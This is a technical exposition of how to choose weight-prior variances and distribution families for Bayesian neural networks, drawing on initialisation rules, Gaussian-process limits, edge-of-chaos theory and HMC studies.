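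Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, had met the same conflict five years earlier for units in their linear range, where the two conditions are $nv = 1$ and $mv = 1$. They compromised on

$$v = \frac{2}{n + m}.$$

For a layer with 100 inputs and 300 outputs, the forward condition requires a weight variance of 0.01, the backward condition requires 0.0033, and the compromise is 0.005. With the compromise, the variance of the signal falls by 50% in the forward pass, and the variance of the gradient grows by 50% in the backward pass.

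He and colleagues found that the conflict hardly matters. If every layer uses its fan-in, the gradient's variance changes by $m/n$ at each layer, but these ratios cancel along the network because one layer's fan-out is normally proportional to the next layer's fan-in. A network that widens from 64 to 512 channels changes the gradient's variance by a factor of 8 in total, regardless of depth. The factor of one half that Glorot's rule omits for ReLU units matters much more, because it compounds. Over 30 layers, Glorot's rule shrinks the standard deviation of the signal about 33,000-fold. In their experiments, a 30-layer network trained with variances from the $2/n$ family but stalled completely under Glorot's rule. Both rules worked at 22 layers, and their error rates were almost identical on a 14-layer network. Although the new rule made the 30-layer network trainable, its error was higher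 than the 14-layer network's.

### Three hidden layers of 100 units

Consider a network with three hidden layers of 100 ReLU units, one output and no biases, in which every weight has a prior variance of 1. The weighted sums in the first hidden layer have variance $\lVert x\rVert^2$. Each of the next three sets of weights multiplies the variance by 100/2 = 50, so the output variance is $50^3 = 125{,}000$ times $\lVert x\rVert^2$. Under He's rule, the variance in the first hidden layer is $2\lVert x\rVert^2/d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, and it stays the same through every later layer.

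With ten inputs, each standardised to variance 1, $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is about 10. The table also includes PyTorch's default for fully connected layers, a uniform distribution with variance $1/(3n)$.

| Weight variance | Output variance | Output standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250,000 | 1,118 |
| 2/fan-in (He) | 2 | 1.4 |
| 2/(fan-in + fan-out) (Glorot) | 0.045 | 0.21 |
| 1/(3 × fan-in) (PyTorch default) | 0.0015 | 0.04 |

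If the targets are also standardised, only He's rule gives outputs of the right size. Under the unit prior, a typical function is a thousand times too large. The PyTorch default puts nearly all its probability on outputs close to zero. An initialiser is therefore safe to use as a prior only after checking which one it is.

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights of one layer by a positive constant multiplies the output by the same constant. The three Gaussian rows of the table therefore describe the same distribution over functions apart from its scale, which depends on the layers' variances only through their product. This does not hold with biases, because scaling a layer's weights does not scale the biases added after them.

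### The second Gaussian in a training recipe

Weight decay supplies another variance. Classification code usually minimises the average loss over $N$ examples plus a penalty,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log p(y_n \mid x_n, w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

Multiplying by $N$ turns the first term into minus the log likelihood and the second into $\frac{N\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$. A Gaussian prior contributes $\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, so

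$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N\lambda}.$$

A common recipe for CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and a weight decay of 0.0005, which gives a Gaussian prior with variance 1/25 = 0.04. The same recipe often uses He's Gaussian initialiser. A 3×3 convolution with 64 input channels has a fan-in of 9 × 64 = 576, so its initial weights have variance 2/576, about 0.0035. The prior variance is 11.5 times the initial variance in this layer and 92 times in a layer with 512 input channels, because the decay is the same everywhere and He's variance shrinks with the fan-in.

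The conversion from weight decay to prior variance depends on the implementation. If the penalty lacks the factor of one half, the prior variance is half as large. If the loss is half the squared error, the prior variance is $s^2/(N\lambda)$, where $s^2$ is the noise variance. Random crops and flips make $N$ ambiguous, because the altered copies are neither new examples nor exact repeats. The AdamW optimiser shrinks the weights directly instead of passing the penalty through its adaptive step sizes, so no fixed Gaussian prior matches its decay exactly.

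The Gaussian implied by the weight decay is formally the better candidate for the prior, because it appears in the objective and little of the starting weights survives the decay in a long run. But hardly anyone chooses a decay of 0.0005 to express a belief about the weights, and as a belief it has strange implications. In the 64-channel network, each layer would multiply the signal variance by 11.5, so ten layers would multiply it by about 40 billion. This problem stays hidden because MAP training never draws a network from the Gaussian, and normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard size, hide it further.

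Neal's view that only the implied distribution over functions has meaning instead supports the initialiser's Gaussian as the more sensible prior, because its outputs have a reasonable size. It is sensible to describe an existing MAP-trained network by the prior in its weight-decay term, and to start from the initialiser's scaling when setting up a new Bayesian model. A variance of 0.04 in every layer worked for optimisation, but it has a different effect when sampling from the posterior.

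### Why groups of weights need their own variances

MacKay's 1992 objection to a single shared variance concerned units of measurement. Suppose a network with tanh units predicts a price from a length. If the length changes from metres to centimetres, each input weight must become 100 times smaller for the network to compute the same function, while the hidden biases and output weights stay the same. If the price changes from thousands of dollars to dollars, the output weights and bias must become 1,000 times larger, while the other parameters stay the same.

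A shared variance gives equivalent networks different prior densities when the input units change. Under a prior variance of 1, an input weight of 2 per metre adds $2^2/2 = 2$ to the minus log prior, while the same weight written as 0.02 per centimetre adds 0.0002. The best fit would then depend on the unit of length. With separate variances for the input weights, the hidden biases and the output weights, rescaling one group's variance absorbs a change of units and leaves the prior over functions unchanged. This gives a reason for the poor agreement that MacKay found between evidence and test error under a single decay rate. Standardising the data removes the arbitrary units, but the groups still differ in fan-in.

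### The wide limit with one hidden layer

Dividing by fan-in also keeps the prior stable as the network grows. Let the output of a network with $H$ hidden units be

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{H} a_j h_j(x),$$

where $b$ has variance $\sigma_b^2$ and each output weight $a_j$ has variance $\sigma_w^2/H$. The hidden units have independent weights from the same distribution, so the $H$ terms in the sum are independent and identically distributed. Each has mean zero, and the covariance between its values at two inputs is $\frac{\sigma_w^2}{H}E[h(x)h(x')]$. Adding $H$ of them cancels the $H$, which gives

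$$K(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,E[h(x)\,h(x')].$$

Neal applies the multivariate central limit theorem to the values of $f$ at any finite set of inputs. As $H$ grows, $f$ therefore converges to a Gaussian process with kernel $K$. The theorem requires each term to have finite variance, so weights with infinite variance lead to a different limit.

If the weight variance stayed at 1, the covariance would grow in proportion to $H$. With ReLU units and unit-variance input weights, the output variance would be $50\lVert x\rVert^2$ at 100 units and $5{,}000\lVert x\rVert^2$ at 10,000. Adding units would drastically change the prior even though the modeller's beliefs had not changed. With the $1/H$ scaling, the prior over functions converges as $H$ grows, and Neal concluded that network size need not be limited to prevent overfitting.

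### The kernel of a deep network

In a deeper network, each layer's inputs are approximately Gaussian because of the layer before, so the same calculation repeats. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, wrote it as a recursion, with $d$ inputs and weight variance $\sigma_w^2$ divided by fan-in:

$$K^{(0)}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{d}, \qquad K^{(\ell)}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,E\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(u')\big].$$

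Here $u$ and $u'$ are Gaussian, with variances and covariance from $K^{(\ell-1)}$. For ReLU units the expectation has a closed form. If $\theta$ is the angle whose cosine is the correlation between $u$ and $u'$, then

$$K^{(\ell)}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2\pi}\sqrt{K^{(\ell-1)}(x,x)\,K^{(\ell-1)}(x',x')}\,\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

Lee and colleagues let the layers become infinitely wide one after another, so that each layer receives exactly Gaussian inputs. In a real network every layer is finite, and one layer's departure from a Gaussian distribution could in principle carry over to the next. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the limit still holds when all the layers grow together, even at different rates. Their proof assumes Gaussian weights and an activation function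 that grows no faster than linearly, as all the common ones do.

They also checked how wide a network must be for the limit to describe it well. On six small datasets, they compared the Gaussian process with Bayesian networks of finite width, using long MCMC runs for the networks. The two agreed closely on five of the six. MCMC takes so much computation that they used only small networks and datasets, but the result suggests that some published Bayesian networks would have given nearly the same predictions as a Gaussian process, which requires no sampling.

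Two inputs at an angle of 60 degrees have a correlation of 0.5. With He's variances and no biases, the recursion gives a correlation of 0.61 after one hidden layer, 0.74 after three, 0.81 after five and 0.90 after ten. The correlation passes 0.95 by the twentieth layer and reaches about 0.99 by the fiftieth. Although He's rule keeps the size of each signal constant, the signals from different inputs become more alike with depth.

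### Order and chaos in depth

Tanh networks can fail in two opposite ways, depending on the variances. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, followed two inputs through a wide random network. The mean square of a layer's weighted sums, $q$, obeys

$$q_\ell = \sigma_w^2\,E\big[\phi(\sqrt{q_{\ell-1}}\,z)^2\big] + \sigma_b^2,$$

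where $z$ is a standard Gaussian, and it often settles at a fixed value $q^*$ within about four layers. The correlation between the two inputs changes more slowly, over about 20 layers. Its fate depends on

$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\,E\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\big],$$

the factor by which a layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby signals. If $\chi$ is below 1, the distance shrinks, and any two inputs eventually produce the same signal (the ordered phase). If $\chi$ is above 1, nearby inputs separate until their correlation falls to some fixed value below 1 (the chaotic phase). Large bias variances favour order, because every input shares the same biases, and large weight variances favour chaos. On the line $\chi = 1$ between the phases, known as the edge of chaos, small differences survive. For tanh units, $\sigma_w^2 = 1.95$ with $\sigma_b^2 = 0.09$ lies on that line.

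*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) connected this to training. In the ordered phase the correlation approaches its limit exponentially, with a characteristic depth of $-1/\ln\chi$ layers. The gradient's variance changes by a factor of $\chi$ per layer, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. The paper trained tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. Training succeeded up to about six characteristic depths, regardless of the dataset, the optimiser or the length of training. At $\chi = 0.9$ that is about 57 layers, and at $\chi = 0.99$ about 600. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, removes the edge between the two phases, and switching off only 1% of units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

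The kernel shows that these facts about training also matter for the prior. Deep in the ordered phase, the outputs at all inputs are almost perfectly correlated, so functions drawn from the prior are nearly constant. Deep in the chaotic phase, a data point gives little information about the function even at nearby inputs.

Lee and colleagues tested this with exact Gaussian process inference, which involves no starting weights or gradients. Across a grid of weight and bias variances, test accuracy was highest near the edge of chaos and fell with distance from it, more sharply for deeper kernels. They attributed part of the drop to limited numerical precision, because differences between kernel entries become too small for the computer to represent. Even with exact arithmetic, noise in the data would hide such small differences. With suitable variances, the Gaussian process for fully connected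 ReLU networks reached 55.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.1% for the best trained network of that type.

ReLU networks do not have these two phases. The correlation between inputs tends to 1 with depth for every choice of variances, as in the example above, and the variances determine only whether the signals stay finite.

### Narrow networks

At finite width, keeping the average signal constant does not keep the typical signal constant. A layer's factor varies from one random network to another, and a long product of such factors with mean 1 is small in most networks and very large in a few. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, calculates that for ReLU layers of $H$ units under He's rule, the logarithm of the squared signal falls by about $5/(2H)$ per layer on average. The typical squared signal therefore falls by about 7% over three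 layers of 100 units, and to about 2% of the mean over 96 layers of 64 units.

For tanh networks the edge of chaos moves to larger weight variances. In simulations at width 64 and a bias variance of 0.05, it moves by 0.14. If the weight variance isn't adjusted for this shift, the median squared gradient falls to 8% of its original size after backpropagation through 96 layers, compared with 83% if it is.

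Caesar also trained networks of width 64 on MNIST for two passes through the data, without normalisation layers. At 32 layers, tanh networks with PyTorch's default variance stayed at chance accuracy, while the usual $1/n$ rule and the edge of chaos both reached about 95%. At 96 layers, the $1/n$ rule averaged 71%, the infinite-width edge of chaos 89%, and the edge corrected for finite width 90%. The last two results are within error of each other, so most of the gain comes from choosing a good point on the edge-of-chaos line. For deeper networks, Caesar recommends points with smaller signals, where tanh is closer to linear.

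An initialiser should preserve the typical signal because a practitioner trains one network, whereas the prior predictive distribution averages over all networks, including the rare ones with huge outputs. Raising He's variance by the factor $e^{5/(2H)}$ preserves the typical signal in a ReLU network, but it multiplies the prior output variance of the 96-layer network by about 42. The prior over functions is strongly heavy-tailed in a deep, narrow network, so no choice of Gaussian variances gives the right value for both the typical signal and the output variance. Making the network wider or shallower removes the conflict.

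### Variances that let wide networks learn features

In the Gaussian process limit, the kernel is fixed before any data arrive, so the hidden units supply fixed features and inference only changes how they are combined. Different outputs also become independent, even though they share hidden units, so learning one task does not help with another. Matthews and colleagues list the loss of a learned hierarchy of features as a reason to avoid the limit in some applications.

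The output weights are the cause. Suppose that fitting the data requires the output at some input to rise by 1, and that the hidden units' values there are of order 1. If all $H$ units contribute equally, each output weight moves by about $1/H$. With a prior variance of $1/H$, these changes add about $H \times \frac{H}{2}\times\frac{1}{H^2} = \frac12$ to the minus log prior, however wide the network. Each weight moves by only $1/\sqrt{H}$ of its prior standard deviation, or 1% at 10,000 units, and the data shift the weights feeding the hidden units just as little.

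Mean-field scaling instead gives the output weights a variance proportional to $1/H^2$. (Poole and Schoenholz also call their theory "mean field", but they use the ordinary $1/H$ variances.) Changing any output weight by $1/H$ now moves it a full standard deviation, so the hidden units must change substantially to fit the data, and features keep adapting however wide the network becomes.

Bayesian inference with this scaling also requires multiplying the log likelihood by $H$, which amounts to a temperature of $1/H$ on the likelihood alone. Otherwise the posterior would stay near the zero function, because the same rise in the output now increases the minus log prior by about $H/2$, or 5,000 at 10,000 units, and an ordinary likelihood cannot improve enough to offset that. The prior predictive distribution is also of little use, because the output's standard deviation at 10,000 units is about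 0.01. Mean-field scaling therefore changes the whole model, and is a poor choice for someone who only wants to adjust a variance.

### A procedure for choosing variances

1. Standardise the inputs, and in regression the targets as well.
2. For ReLU units, use weight variance $1/d$ in the first layer, where $d$ is the number of inputs, and 2/fan-in in the other hidden layers. Every weighted sum then has variance 1. For tanh units, take a pair of weight and bias variances on the edge of chaos and divide the weight variance by the fan-in.
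3. Decide what output variance $V$ is plausible before seeing any data, and give the last layer of a ReLU network weight variance $2V$/fan-in. In regression with standardised targets, $V$ near 1 is a reasonable start. In classification, a $V$ of 100 would make most random networks almost certain of one class.
4. Run the kernel recursion to the planned depth for a typical pair of inputs. If their correlation is so close to 1 that the noise would hide the difference, use fewer layers or another activation function.
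5. For a ReLU network with $L$ hidden layers of $H$ units, compute $5L/(2H)$. Below about 0.1, the typical and average squared signals agree to within 10%. If the value is much larger, widen the network.
6. For MAP training, convert each layer's prior variance $v$ into its own decay constant, $1/(Nv)$. With 50,000 examples and He's variance, the 64-channel convolution needs 0.0058, more than ten times the usual 0.0005.
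7. If the results call for adjustment, put one multiplier on the variance of each group of weights and tune it by the evidence or on held-out data. In a ReLU network without biases, the multipliers for different layers all rescale the output in the same way, so under full Bayesian inference a single one on the last layer is enough.

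## Why independent Gaussian weights are the default, and what they assume

A prior's variance sets the typical size of the weights but not the shape of their distribution. Nearly everyone chooses independent Gaussians, often with one variance throughout the network. Arbel and colleagues know of no theoretical evidence that this choice is better than others, and attribute its popularity to the Gaussian's well-studied mathematical properties. There are several more specific arguments for independent Gaussians, but most support less than they seem to.

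### Maximum entropy

The entropy of a density $p$, which is $-\int p\log p$, measures how spread out it is. In 1968 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing the prior with the largest entropy among all those that agree with what the modeller knows. If the modeller knows the mean and variance of a weight and nothing else, that prior is Gaussian. To see why, let $p$ be any density with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $g$ be the Gaussian with the same mean and variance. Then

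$$-\int p\log p \;\le\; -\int p\log g \;=\; \tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2).$$

The inequality holds because the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p$ and $g$ is never negative. The equality holds because $\log g$ is quadratic in the weight, so its average depends only on the variance. For a vector of weights with known variances, the same argument gives independent Gaussians, since any dependence between the weights lowers the entropy.

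The maximum-entropy distribution depends on what the modeller claims to know. As *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* notes, fixing nothing gives a uniform distribution, and fixing the first two moments gives a Gaussian. Fixing the average absolute value of a weight instead gives a Laplace prior. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data*, which discusses priors for scientific measurements, doubts that a practitioner ever knows only a mean and a variance. That is even less likely for a weight, which has no meaning on its own. According to *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (2023), the variances in common use are fairly small and were not chosen with entropy in mind either.

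The Gaussian's entropy advantage is also small. At variance 1, its entropy is 1.419 nats, compared with 1.405 for a logistic distribution and 1.347 for a Laplace distribution. Maximising the entropy of the weights does not produce a wide variety of functions, because a deep ReLU network with Gaussian weights gives nearly the same output for every input of a given size.

### Weight decay, computation and initialisers

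Weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior under MAP estimation, but other penalties correspond to other priors in the same way. The success of weight decay therefore shows only that it has helped people find good single weight vectors, which is little evidence about averages over the whole posterior.

Computation is a more solid reason. Variational inference maximises the expected log likelihood minus the divergence between the approximate posterior and the prior. If the prior on a weight has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and the approximate posterior is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the divergence is

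$$\frac12\left(\frac{v+m^2}{\sigma^2} - 1 + \log\frac{\sigma^2}{v}\right).$$

For the single-weight model, with $m = 1.6$, $v = 0.2$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the divergence is 1.68 nats. Most other priors have no such formula, so the program has to estimate the divergence from sampled weights. This adds little computation because the program already samples weights to estimate the likelihood term. Bayes by Backprop, a variational method from 2015 that Arbel and colleagues describe, can be used with complex priors.

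A Gaussian prior also makes HMC easier to tune. HMC simulates a particle moving over the log density, starting each time with a random momentum. If the density is an isotropic Gaussian with standard deviation $\alpha$, each weight oscillates like a mass on a spring, with period $2\pi\alpha$. After a quarter of a period, $\pi\alpha/2$, the position depends only on the random momentum, so the new sample is independent of the old one. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used this trajectory length for real networks in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, reasoning that the prior sets most of the posterior's scale. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, one sample takes about 70,000 gradient evaluations on the full dataset.

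Gaussian priors can match standard initialisers in variance, but this does not justify the Gaussian shape. He's rule of setting the variance to 2/fan-in follows for any independent weights that are symmetric around zero, and PyTorch's default initialiser is uniform. Good training from Gaussian starting weights is therefore not evidence for a Gaussian prior over another symmetric distribution. An isotropic prior does not match the variances either, because it gives every weight the same variance, while initialisers scale the variance by fan-in.

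### Maxwell's theorem

If the weights in a vector are independent and their joint density depends only on the vector's length, then they must be Gaussian with equal variances. This is Maxwell's theorem, which James Clerk Maxwell used for the velocities of gas molecules.

The proof needs only two weights. Let each have density $f$. Independence and rotation invariance together require

$$f(w_1)f(w_2) = g(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$$

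for some function $g$. Setting $w_2 = 0$ gives $g(a) = f(0)f(\sqrt a)$, and substituting this back gives $g(a)\,g(b) = g(0)\,g(a+b)$. The function $\log\big(g(a)/g(0)\big)$ is therefore additive, and a continuous additive function is a straight line through zero. So $f(w)$ is proportional to $e^{-cw^2}$ for some constant $c$.

Rotating the weights of a first-layer unit has the same effect as rotating the input the other way, so an isotropic Gaussian prior treats all directions in input space alike. A Laplace prior instead favours units that respond to one input at a time. With variance 1, it gives the weights (1, 0) about 1.8 times the density of (0.71, 0.71), although both vectors have length 1.

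Rotation invariance is a reason to use a Gaussian if the input coordinates are arbitrary mixtures, because there is then no reason to favour any direction. The argument is weaker for pixels or named measurements, because a rotation mixes things that the modeller knows to be different. Rotation is also a poor guide for the hidden layers, because a ReLU acts on each unit separately and rotating a layer's signals changes the function.

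The main alternatives drop either rotation invariance or independence. Independent Laplace or logistic weights are not rotation-invariant. A multivariate Student-t distribution, in which all the weights share one random scale, is rotation-invariant but makes the weights dependent.

### When the family stops mattering

In a wide network, the choice between independent weight priors of equal variance often makes little difference. By the central limit theorem, each unit's input after the first hidden layer is nearly Gaussian whatever distribution the weights have, provided that their variance is finite. Fortuin notes that, under mild conditions, the posterior over functions converges when the prior does, so the posteriors are similar too.

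The first layer is an exception, because the number of inputs stays fixed as the network widens. The limiting kernel still depends on the distribution of the first-layer weights, through the average $E[\phi(w\cdot x)\,\phi(w\cdot x')]$. For example, with ReLU units, no biases and first-layer weights of variance 1, the correlation between the network's outputs at the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) is $\frac12(E|w|)^2$. This is 0.32 for Gaussian weights, 0.25 for Laplace weights, and 0.20 for Student-t weights with three degrees of freedom.

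When an input has many coordinates of similar size, the first layer's sums are also nearly Gaussian, so these differences shrink. They persist when only a few coordinates are non-zero, as when each word in a vocabulary has its own input coordinate.

### What the default assumes

A Gaussian prior with variance 1, often described as vague, is vague about any single weight but tightly constrains the norm of many independent weights together. The squared norm of $d$ such weights has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. For a million weights, the squared norm is 1,000,000 give or take about 1,400, so the norm is 1,000 give or take about 0.7. If the weights had a root-mean-square size of 0.9 instead of 1, their norm would be 900, which is 141 standard deviations from its expected value. In Fortuin's words, the prior forces the posterior mass onto "a thin spherical subspace", which rarely reflects anything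 the modeller knows.

Weight decay differs from Bayesian inference under the same Gaussian prior. The prior density is highest at the zero vector, where weight decay pulls the weights, but practically no draws from the prior land near it. A MAP estimate can therefore have a far smaller norm than a typical posterior sample.

Independent, identically distributed weights also assume that no unit or position is special. A unit with 100 incoming weights of variance 1 has a weight norm of about 10, with a standard deviation of 0.7, so all the units in a layer are about equally strong and it is very unlikely that any is nearly switched off. In an image filter, weights at adjacent positions are no more related under the prior than weights at opposite corners, although neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

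A Gaussian prior also gives some weight vectors higher density than others that compute the same function. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant does not change the output. If the incoming weights have norm 10 and the outgoing weights have norm 0.1, they contribute about 50 to the minus log prior when the prior variance is 1. The equivalent weights with both norms equal to 1 contribute only 1, so their density is about $e^{49}$ times higher. When the layers have different prior variances, the density is highest when the norms are in the same ratio as the prior standard deviations.

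### Architecture or weights?

These assumptions matter only if they affect predictions. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that a prior over weights has no meaning on its own, and that most of the useful assumptions come from the architecture. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same filters at every position in an image, whatever the prior over its weights.

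They cite an experiment in which passing CIFAR-10 images through an untrained convolutional network with random weights raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 54% to 71%. Adding a penalty on squared weights gained only two more points. They also drew random weights for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and compared its outputs on pairs of handwritten digits. At every prior variance they tried, the outputs were more strongly correlated for two images of the same digit than for images of different digits.

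A prior variance of 10 makes nearly every sampled network assign most CIFAR-10 images to one class. Wilson and Izmailov attribute this to a badly chosen scale, which a smaller variance corrects. Even at variance 10, the posterior samples adapted quickly as the training set grew from 10 to 100 to 1,000 examples. They think the covariance between outputs at different inputs matters more than the scale, because its influence persists even with very large datasets. When they varied the prior variance, performance was poor at very small values and barely changed at large ones. This sweep used SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights SGD visits late in training, so it may understate the prior's effect on the exact posterior.

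Fortuin's review, by contrast, calls the routine use of standard Gaussians "troubling". Modellers sometimes defend vague priors with the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which states that enough data make the prior irrelevant, but its conditions often fail in practice. A bad prior can also lead modellers who compare networks by their evidence to pick a worse one. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2021) proposes examining the weights of ordinary trained networks and, if they differ strongly from an isotropic Gaussian, including those differences in the prior.

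Both sides agree that only the prior over functions matters. They disagree about how much the weight prior affects it for a fixed architecture. Settling this requires inference accurate enough to isolate the prior's effect.

### The HMC experiments

Izmailov and colleagues came closest to that standard. They ran HMC on the full training data, using 512 of Google's TPU chips. They tested a 20-layer residual network on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images and a text classifier on IMDB film reviews. They left out random crops and flips, and replaced batch normalisation because it makes training examples depend on one another. For CIFAR-10 they drew 240 samples from each of three chains, and each sample took about an hour. The total computation equalled more than 60 million passes through the data with SGD.

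The comparison of prior variances was much smaller, with one chain of 40 samples for each value. Variances that were too small hurt performance by regularising too strongly. Large variances did much less harm, and a wide range of values worked well. Every variance tested outperformed ordinary SGD training.

Their explanation is that a large prior variance favours very confident classifiers, and that beyond some point the predicted probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that a larger variance changes nothing. The average over many overconfident networks can still be well calibrated if the networks disagree. On some test images, the HMC chain moved back and forth between networks that gave the true class a probability near 1 and networks that gave it a probability near 0.

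The flat response to the prior variance on CIFAR-10 may be partly due to the network's normalisation layers. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by a constant has almost no effect on the output, so the prior variance of most layers can hardly affect the prior over functions. The text classifier also responded weakly to the prior variance, but a plain network without normalisation could be more sensitive.

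They also compared three families of prior on IMDB, with one chain of 80 samples for each. The Gaussian and logistic priors had variance 1/40, and the mixture prior combined two Gaussians with variances 1/40 and 1/160. The calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Prior | Accuracy | Log likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.866 | −0.311 | 0.029 |
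| Mixture of two Gaussians | 0.863 | −0.317 | 0.025 |
| Logistic | 0.869 | −0.304 | 0.024 |

The logistic prior was slightly better on all three measures. On the standard IMDB test set of 25,000 reviews, it classified 75 more reviews correctly than the Gaussian, but a single chain per prior gives no estimate of the sampling noise. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the details of the weight prior have a minor effect compared with the architecture.

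That conclusion holds for the priors they tested, which are similar to one another. A logistic weight falls more than five standard deviations from zero about once in 4,300 draws. That is far more often than a Gaussian weight does, but a Cauchy weight takes large values much more often still. None of the three priors made weights dependent on one another or gave different layers different variances. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a Gaussian with a reasonable variance is an adequate default, but weak evidence about priors that differ from it more sharply.

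### A defence from symmetry

Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, defend the isotropic Gaussian on different grounds. They study networks with more units than the task requires, in which many weight vectors compute the same function, and argue that a prior should respect these symmetries. They start with a linear network with one input, one output and $M$ hidden units. Its output stays the same if the hidden units swap places, if both weights of a unit change sign, or if the same rotation acts on the incoming and outgoing weights. An isotropic Gaussian respects all three symmetries. It does not respect the rescaling symmetry, in which one weight of a unit is multiplied by a constant and the other is divided by it, but the matching prior has a density proportional to $1/(w\,w')$ for the two weights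 of a unit, which does not integrate to a finite value.

Breaking the rescaling symmetry has an exact consequence for the posterior of a ReLU network without biases, which Kobialka and colleagues call balancedness. Let layer $l$ have $d_l$ weights with prior variance $\tau_l^2$, and let $\mathcal L$ be minus the log likelihood. Integration by parts under the posterior gives

$$E\big[\langle W_l, \nabla_{W_l}\mathcal L\rangle\big] + \frac{E\lVert W_l\rVert^2}{\tau_l^2} = d_l.$$

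Increasing all the weights of any one layer by 1% increases the output by 1%, whichever layer it is, so the first term is the same for every layer. It follows that

$$\frac{E\lVert W_l\rVert^2}{\tau_l^2} - d_l$$

is also the same for every layer. Under the prior alone, this quantity is zero. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the data raise the expected squared norm of a layer with 1,000 weights to 1,050. A layer with 10,000 weights in the same network must then have an expected squared norm of 10,050. The increase is 5% in the small layer and 0.5% in the large one, so large layers stay closer to the prior.

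A network can also split one unit's weights among redundant units. Suppose a small network fits the data. A larger network can replace one of its ReLU units with $k$ copies, multiplying the incoming and outgoing weights of copy $m$ by $\sqrt{\rho_m}$, where the shares $\rho_m$ add up to 1. Each copy supplies a fraction $\rho_m$ of the original output, so the function is unchanged, and so is the sum of squared weights. All such splits have the same likelihood and the same Gaussian prior density, so they form a continuous surface of equally probable weight vectors.

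Kobialka and colleagues show that close to this surface the shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter $(p+1)/2$ for $p$ inputs. With 99 inputs and four copies, each share has mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.03, so each copy's weights are about half the size of the original's. With $k$ copies the weights shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt k$, so their average values approach zero as the network widens. The result assumes that the posterior puts substantial mass near the solutions with the smallest norm. This is doubtful for a large network, because typical samples lie on the prior's thin shell and have a much larger norm.

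Any independent, identically distributed prior allows hidden units to swap places, but among independent priors only the Gaussian makes all splits of a unit into copies equally probable, by the same algebra as in Maxwell's theorem. For ReLU networks, this is a better symmetry argument than the rotation of hidden units, which applies only to linear networks. Under a Laplace prior, an equal split into four copies doubles the penalty, which favours keeping a single unit. Someone who wants to prune the network after training might well prefer the Laplace prior for that reason.

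### Why posterior weights look like the prior

Redundancy also makes the posterior distribution of individual weights resemble their prior, which Kobialka and colleagues call prior conformity. Near a good fit, a small change in the weights affects the training outputs only through the gradients of those outputs. With $n$ training examples and one output, there are at most $n$ independent gradients. Moving the weights in any direction perpendicular to all of them leaves the training outputs unchanged to first order, so the posterior variance in that direction equals the prior variance.

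A network with ten inputs, three hidden layers of 100 units, one output and no biases has 21,100 weights. With 1,000 training examples, at least 20,100 directions are flat. In this approximation, the average posterior variance of a weight is at least 95% of its prior variance, however well the network fits the data. Izmailov and colleagues similarly found that most weights in their HMC samples had a posterior standard deviation close to that of the prior.

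Kobialka and colleagues checked this with unusually large numbers of samples, using a network with four hidden layers of 16 units for the tabular datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Chains | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | regression | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Ionosphere | two-class classification | 8,000 | 8 million |
| Bikesharing | regression | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Fashion-MNIST (small convolutional network) | image classification | 1,000 | 1 million |

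The distributions of weights in the middle layers closely matched the Gaussian prior. Those in the first and last layers often did not, and some had several peaks or were much more concentrated. The samples also retained complicated correlations between weights. Predictive performance levelled off after 10 to 20 chains, which suggests that useful sampling does not need budgets of this size. On the airfoil data, ten chains had a test error of 0.14, compared with 0.29 for an ensemble of 125 ordinary networks that used about the same computation. This shows that an isotropic Gaussian can work well with good sampling. The benchmarks compared inference methods, not priors, so they do not show how the Gaussian ranks against other families.

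A posterior that resembles the prior is not evidence for the prior either. In a linear model with 100 weights, each with prior variance 1, a single noise-free example in which every input is 1 and the target is 2 fixes the sum of the weights at exactly 2. Yet each weight has posterior mean 0.02 and variance 0.99, almost the same as under the prior, and the correlation between any two weights is only −0.01. Nearly everything the model has learned is about the sum, which a plot of any single weight would not show. With a prior variance of 4, each weight would have posterior variance 3.96 and match that prior equally well.

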